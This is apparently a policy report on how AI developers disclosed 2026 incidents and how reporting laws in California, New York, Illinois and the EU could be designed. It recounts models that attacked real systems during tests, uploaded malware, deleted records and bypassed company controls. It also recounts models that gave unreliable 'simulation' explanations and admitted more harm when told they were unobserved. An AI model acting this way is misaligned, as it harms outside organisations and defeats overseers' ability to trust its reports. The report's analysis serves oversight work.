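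Testers can also report incidents themselves. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, six days after finding the three breaches, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. An operational failure here meant that people had set up the test wrongly, whereas an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic thought the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real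 systems for part of the exercise.

By 31 August, the company still blamed poor operational security but had also identified two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, the company concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, although it still believed the breaches would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

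#### The experiments behind the revision

The July explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their situation. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested this claim by restarting the model from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

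Anthropic also showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model was during the test. When Anthropic asked about possible harm, the model admitted more if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answer. These results suggest that the model's statements about being in a simulation were unreliable evidence of why it acted. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

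The new work also weakened one of the more reassuring parts of the July account. An internal research model had stopped its attack after finding evidence that its target was real. Anthropic had called this grounds for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents were too few for firm conclusions. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

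In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was a simulation.

#### What an early report can get right

Anthropic blamed its mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. It could have waited until September to publish a better explanation, but the affected organisations would have spent six more weeks without knowing that a model had obtained their passwords. They did not need the explanation to change those passwords.

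The first explanation still mattered to other developers, who could have protected themselves by checking their network settings if an open connection had been the only fault. But if the models also tend to explain away evidence that a target is real, the same behaviour could appear in any test or product where a model has access to outside systems. A regulator that had closed the case after the July report would have missed this risk.

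In July, Anthropic wrote that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report was right about how many organisations the three breaches had affected and roughly when they happened, but it omitted some of the damage and was wrong about much of the cause.

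The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, and that it corrected an earlier safety report in its risk report on the matter.

The company also wrote the September account itself, and it had examined the January breach less thoroughly than the others. It signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

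OpenAI set narrower terms for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan, the three reviewers (two from METR and one from Redwood Research) covered roughly the week of the breach and had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, thought these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on developers for access and have to avoid endangering it. His objection also applies to Anthropic's investigation, even though its terms are broader.

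### Reasons for delay and complaints about it

OpenAI did not say when it learned about the German website. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied any pressure from its lawyers, a narrower denial than the employees' claim about executives called for. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the site. The group took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

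OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it. It argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. The resemblance is a weak reason not to report it, because the agents used the German website before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about that use before July, a prompt report could have warned other companies that its agents were coordinating through outside websites.

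AI developers lacked a common standard for reporting failures, and Anthropic and OpenAI evidently used different thresholds. Anthropic published an account of one form that ended up in a spam folder, while OpenAI kept quiet about thousands of edits to someone else's website. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the case, but the Commission would not say when it had arrived, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, notes that OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such incidents and disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

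Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive. He said its direct implications were minor, but he was concerned about the delay because a similar failure elsewhere could do more damage.

The Philadelphia police called the whole delay "unacceptable". Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that city officials criticised both the late discovery and the wait until 7 October. The police met Anthropic the next day and then published their own account before the company's report came out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that they did so for transparency. The spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, but the police didn't think this excused an AI system for posing as a witness.

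Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact." It did not name the organisations involved, partly because some had asked it not to and partly to avoid drawing attention to weaknesses in their websites. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective thought the company had disclosed too little and should investigate the causes further. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, Anthropic plans to report more examples as it finds them.

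Irregular told Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, that it appreciated the "collaboration and transparency" of its client, Anthropic, and Anthropic thanked Irregular for its help. Centers reports, however, that critics dismissed Irregular's account of the damage as "marketing spin."

### Failures that nobody has reported

Each of these cases became public because a developer chose to disclose it, an affected organisation came forward, or outsiders exposed it. As with export violations, the cases that nobody revealed are missing from the record, so the published delays can't show how long a typical incident stays hidden.

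METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much a count of failures depends on which companies publish them. METR searched public documents and found 21 incidents in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, but only three in an OpenAI blog post. Two more came from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may have described more of its failures in enough detail for METR to include them, so these numbers don't show that Claude misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR also warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had kept to themselves or failed to notice.

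The same problem makes it risky to compare the two companies' records in 2026, because a developer that searches more transcripts will usually find more failures. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts searched would give a fairer comparison, if the companies defined incidents the same way and tested their models on similar tasks. According to 24h, Anthropic has not published how many incidents it found, so outsiders can't calculate this rate even for the company that has described its search in most detail.

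## AI reporting laws and what the evidence implies for their design

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in 2026, no general US law required them to. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA explained in September that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test unless the behaviour also exposes private data, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under the rules of a particular industry. Three states and the EU have written reporting duties specifically for AI developers. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline.

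### Three states with the same trigger

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The four kinds are:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs
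- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control.

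The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word. The main differences are in the reporting deadlines and the fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
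| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
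| Facts found after the first report | Developer may amend | Developer may amend | Developer may amend |
| Protection | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |

New York's final code keeps two starting points for the reporting deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), which could cause disputes. Suppose an engineer reads a transcript on 1 March that would convince any reasonable colleague that a critical safety incident occurred, but a committee doesn't formally determine this until 20 March. In Illinois, the report is due on 4 March. In New York, a developer could argue that it has until 23 March. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would give developers the same excuse carmakers had for putting off a conclusion. Illinois avoided the problem by not using a determination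 as a starting point.

The maximum fine is the same for an incident report that arrives a day late as for one that never arrives, although a court can consider how severe the violation was. Illinois's law does include a daily penalty, but it doesn't apply to missing incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a large developer that operates in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts can owe $1,000 a day.

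The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that could owe them. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of what it makes in a year. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but these laws don't fine them for failing to do so.

None of the three states reduces penalties for prompt reporting. Journalists can't obtain a report through a records request, but the California and New York laws don't stop a prosecutor or an injured person from using one in a case. Officials may also pass reports to other parts of government.

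### What applies in Europe now

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists limits of two days for a widespread infringement of fundamental rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The period begins once the provider knows of the incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. *Serious incident reporting*, a guide from another vendor, Standard Intelligence, says the provider can send an initial report first.

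It is debatable whether Article 73's reporting duty already applies. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules. But Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed provisions, so it may have taken effect when the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Even if it did, the EU also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

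The duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, already apply. National Law Review reports that the EU did not delay the reporting duties for the largest of these models. They took effect in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date in 2025.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that collects documents on the Act, gives four deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model helped to cause.

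| Type of serious incident | First report due after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

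A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the developer has done in response. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The code covers a model's whole life, so a developer can't leave out an incident because it happened during testing. Reports go to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office is now also the sole supervisor of systems that a developer builds on its own model. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover,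 the maximum is €300 million, far above any fine in the state laws.

### Demands, plans and bills

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but named no penalty for those that didn't. By itself, such a demand gives a developer little reason to report an incident that nobody else is likely to find.

Australia plans to let a new AI safety regulator punish companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, Information Age reports. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules. Another suggestion was an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government has promised more details by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027,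 so the reporting deadline and any protection for developers that meet it could still change.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican in the US Congress, has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, developers of the most capable models would have seven days from discovering an incident to report it to the Commerce Department, and would send updates as they learned more. They would have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if nobody had been harmed. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The announcement mentions no penalty for developers that fail to report.

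A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than the bill. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

A federal duty would not automatically replace the state ones. California and New York let a developer follow a federal rule instead only if state officials find it at least substantially equivalent. Moran's seven-day deadline would be shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours, and his list of incidents is wider than either state's. New York officials would have to decide whether the wider list made up for the longer deadline. Illinois also requires a federal substitute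 to include independent audits.

### Two breaches under each rule

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal and the January breach that Anthropic missed in its first search show how much these differences matter. We can suppose that every rule had been in force at the time and covered both companies.

The two breaches probably would not have counted as critical safety incidents under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. No one is known to have died or been injured, and nobody stole model weights. An unsupervised cyberattack can be part of a catastrophic risk, but neither breach came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The models attacked outsiders, and nothing in the published accounts shows that they deceived their developers to get around monitoring. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either, because it covers only incidents that meet one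 of the four definitions.

The July attack on Hugging Face comes closer to being reportable, because OpenAI's agents bypassed the company's own controls. But OpenAI would still have had to judge that the agents used deception and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception is the only trigger in the state laws that doesn't require harm, and it depends on why a model behaved as it did, which developers often learn last. A developer that sincerely believes its first, more innocent explanation therefore has nothing to report. Anthropic took until September to conclude that its models' behaviour in the breaches had been misaligned.

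The EU code would probably have covered the January breach as a cyberattack. Whether it would have covered the Medicare breach is less certain, because a breach has to be "serious" to qualify and Australia's prime minister called this one's direct implications minor. Moran's bill might have covered both as evidence of a capability to attack critical infrastructure. Article 73 would have covered neither, since neither agent seems to have been working as part of a high-risk system.

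The deadlines in the table are based on an assumed discovery date of 30 June for OpenAI's Medicare breach, because no press account gives the date. Anthropic found its breach on an unspecified day in August. For the state laws, the deadlines also depend on the assumption that the breaches met the definition.

| Rule | Reportable? | Medicare breach due | January breach due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably neither | 15 July | 16 August to 15 September |
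| New York and Illinois | Probably neither | 3 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code | January breach, perhaps Medicare | 5 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Perhaps both | 7 July | 8 August to 7 September |
| White House demand | Unclear | Immediately | Immediately |
| Australian plan | Medicare breach | "Rapidly" | Unclear |

Anthropic publicly disclosed the January breach on 9 September. If that had been its first report, it would have been late under the EU code, Moran's bill and the New York and Illinois laws, no matter when Anthropic discovered the breach. It would have met California's deadline only if Anthropic discovered the breach on or after 25 August. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach in September, so OpenAI would have missed every fixed deadline unless it too had discovered the breach late.

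None of these reporting periods would have started in January, when the breach happened, because Anthropic had the transcript but nobody had read it. The EU code's period starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and the state laws' periods start when it discovers the incident or learns the facts. If the periods could also start when a developer should have known, a regulator could argue that they started on 24 July, when Anthropic found three similar breaches but missed a batch of transcripts. California's deadline would then have been 8 August, still more than six months after the breach.

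### Three positions on how to get reports

Supporters of strict deadlines with penalties argue that developers will otherwise choose what to disclose. California's legislators found that some developers did not report consistently enough, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardised and objective. Albanese said of the Medicare breach that "it can't be allowed to happen again". Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

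Some supporters of AI reporting laws think the existing duties are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Services Australia's record supports this objection, since the agency missed its legal deadlines for years and improved after auditors examined its work.

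People who favour protected, non-punitive reporting argue that an authority can't learn from mistakes it never hears about. They expect a frightened organisation to involve its lawyers first and disclose as little as possible. Wei and Heim's survey evidence on physicians supports them, as do the falls in aviation reporting after courts threatened to expose reporters. The European Commission has moved slightly in this direction. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

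A purely voluntary reporting scheme would work less well for AI developers than for pilots. Hundreds of thousands of aviation staff can each report a mistake, and a colleague may report the same event. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each decides centrally what to publish. If one opts out, the authority loses reports on a large share of incidents.

The third position combines a legal duty to report with a safe harbour. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the 2026 paper on AI agents, points to European aviation, where staff must report but the rules protect people who make honest mistakes. Supporters of this position argue that punishing people who don't report and protecting those who do works better than doing either alone, and Denmark's law is their best example.

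Much of the disagreement depends on what developers fear. The Australian police opened no criminal investigation into the Medicare breach, so a promise of leniency would have given OpenAI nothing. It had more reason to fear angry customers and politicians, and a regulator can't protect it from them. A penalty for failing to report would still have applied. A developer that fears being sued over a harmful failure might say more if the law limited how its reports could be used in court.

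The aviation safe harbour also protects individuals, while the AI reporting duties fall on companies. Denmark could protect an air traffic controller from punishment and still require their employer to fix the problem. A similar AI law could protect an engineer from dismissal for reporting a breach, and the company from a fine over a breach it reports, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. This would address the complaint that a company can escape liability for harm by filing a report, but the risk of compensation claims would still give the company a reason not to report.

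### Five design choices

#### Starting the clock at reasonable suspicion

The GM ignition switch case is the best argument for starting the reporting deadline early. GM's duty to report began only with a formal determination, so engineers and committees could put off that conclusion for years. Medical device makers have to report as soon as they suspect a problem, and in most cases with valid dates they met the deadline. The Illinois law and the EU code already take this approach. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves more room for argument about when the deadline starts.

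The device record shows that companies can comply with such a rule, but not that the rule makes them report sooner than another would. Device makers also get clearer warning signs than most AI failures provide. A hospital tells a manufacturer that a patient died, whereas an AI developer may have only a transcript in which a model claims to be in a simulation.

Developers could also send a regulator more reports of suspected incidents than it can handle. Anthropic's scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million transcripts, and a closer review confirmed four breaches. If every sign of access had required a report, Anthropic would have filed about 2.3 million reports for each breach. The law should therefore require a report only when a developer has done a basic check and still suspects a specific serious event, such as entry into someone else's system. Gailmard and colleagues' advice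 to begin with a narrow set of severe events would help, although the state laws cover so narrow a set that they miss most of the incidents in 2026.

#### Requiring staged reports

Anthropic's first account of its three breaches was good enough to warn the victims but wrong about much of the cause. This supports requiring a short first notice followed by an update, but the state laws require only the notice. Under California's law, a developer that later learns its explanation was wrong "may" send a correction. Under the EU code, a developer that reported on 30 July would have had to send an update by 27 August. Anthropic first revised its explanation on 31 August and again on 9 September.

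Nobody has tested whether staged reports produce better information than a single later one. Most existing examples of staged reporting also come from cyberattacks, in which the organisation is a victim and has little reason to defend the attacker. An AI developer investigating its own model may prefer to blame a contractor or a network setting. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the model's transcripts along with the explanation, so that someone else can check the explanation.

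The code's final deadline is also weak because the 60 days start only when the developer has taken corrective measures. A slow developer can postpone the final report, but it has to keep sending updates every four weeks. Short notices take little work, so developers may also file more of them. The code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, which limits the paperwork but can hide how often a failure recurs. Asking for the number of incidents in each combined report would solve this.

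#### Requiring developers to search their logs

Anthropic took at least 182 days to find the January breach, and a shorter reporting deadline could have saved at most 39 days after that. A duty to look for failures could have reduced the longer delay, and developers may need such a duty because looking can leave them worse off. BD also found many events it should have reported when it reviewed old service records after an FDA inspection.

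Existing AI rules stop just short of requiring developers to search for incidents. The EU code commits developers to track information about incidents and to check police reports, news, social media and incident databases. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that evidence of an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the provider knows there is a problem. The states require large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow what they publish. A developer that promises a monthly search can therefore be fined for skipping it, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine.

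The evidence is limited because it comes largely from one company, which searched while the whole industry was under scrutiny. The company's automated reviewers also missed cases, so a developer could run a search that finds almost nothing and claim to have complied. An auditor could test the search by planting invented incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers' safety frameworks from 2028, and these could include such a test. The law would also have to set how long developers must keep raw transcripts, because the code's five-year rule covers the information they gather about incidents, not every transcript that may contain an undiscovered one.

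The most careful developers would file the most reports, so they might look the most dangerous unless every developer also had to publish how many transcripts it searched, as Anthropic did.

#### Capping the penalty for late but unprompted reports

A developer that has missed its deadline needs a reason to report anyway, and California's law doesn't guarantee one. If the attorney general sought the full $1 million for both late reports and silence, a developer with a 20% chance of being caught would do better to stay silent, because its expected fine would be only $200,000. Reporting late would be cheaper only if the fine for it were below that amount, and the fine would have to be lower still if reporting also lost the developer customers.

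Lost customers make this much harder. Suppose publicity would cost a developer $2 million, the incident itself broke no rule, and a late report carries no fine. If the chance of detection is 20%, reporting is cheaper only when the penalty for silence is at least $8 million. If audits raise the chance to 50%, that minimum falls to $2 million. Adding a late charge capped at $0.5 million raises the minimum to $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A cap is therefore of little use on its own, but it could work alongside searches and audits that make discovery more likely.

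This choice is based more on arithmetic than on evidence. The closest real example, the offshore tax programmes, changed the penalties for confessing while banks were handing over customers' data, so nobody can tell how many people confessed because of the change in penalties. "Unprompted" is also hard to define. Extreme Networks came forward days before a newspaper article, and US prosecutors decided this was too late for full credit. An AI rule could require the developer to report before it learns that an authority, a victim or a journalist knows about the incident.

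A cap shouldn't produce many trivial reports, because it gives developers no new reason to report things the law doesn't cover. It could lead them to hold old cases and file them together, as the maker of one glucose monitor did when it recalled the device. Applying the cap to each incident instead of each filing would remove the saving from filing them together.

#### Punishing concealment more than lateness

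The largest penalties in product safety followed deception. GM forfeited $900 million after admitting it had concealed a defect, and Royal Sovereign was penalized after giving regulators a false answer about fires. But the state AI laws set the same maximum penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk as for a late report. A California developer that failed to report an incident and then lied about it might owe $2 million for two violations, which would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

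A higher penalty works only if there is a real chance of detection, and AI developers may be harder to catch than manufacturers. Burning dehumidifiers and fatal crashes leave evidence outside the company, but the only evidence of a breach that the victim never noticed may be in the developer's own logs. A larger penalty makes deleting those logs more attractive. The law should therefore treat deleting them as concealment, even if the regulator cannot prove what they contained.

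Employees are the most likely source of evidence, but the protection the Californian law gives them is narrow. It covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are exposing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who revealed something like the Medicare breach might not qualify, because the company had no duty under the law to report it. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, but a wider definition of a reportable incident would protect more staff and bring in more reports.

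If the definition of concealment is vague, cautious lawyers will send regulators everything, as banks did when fines for missed reports rose. A narrower rule could cover deleting records, giving false answers and ordering staff to keep quiet about a reportable incident. It should not cover an honest early explanation that later proves wrong. California and New York already exempt developers' good-faith statements that were reasonable when made. This exemption matters most to developers that report before they understand what happened.
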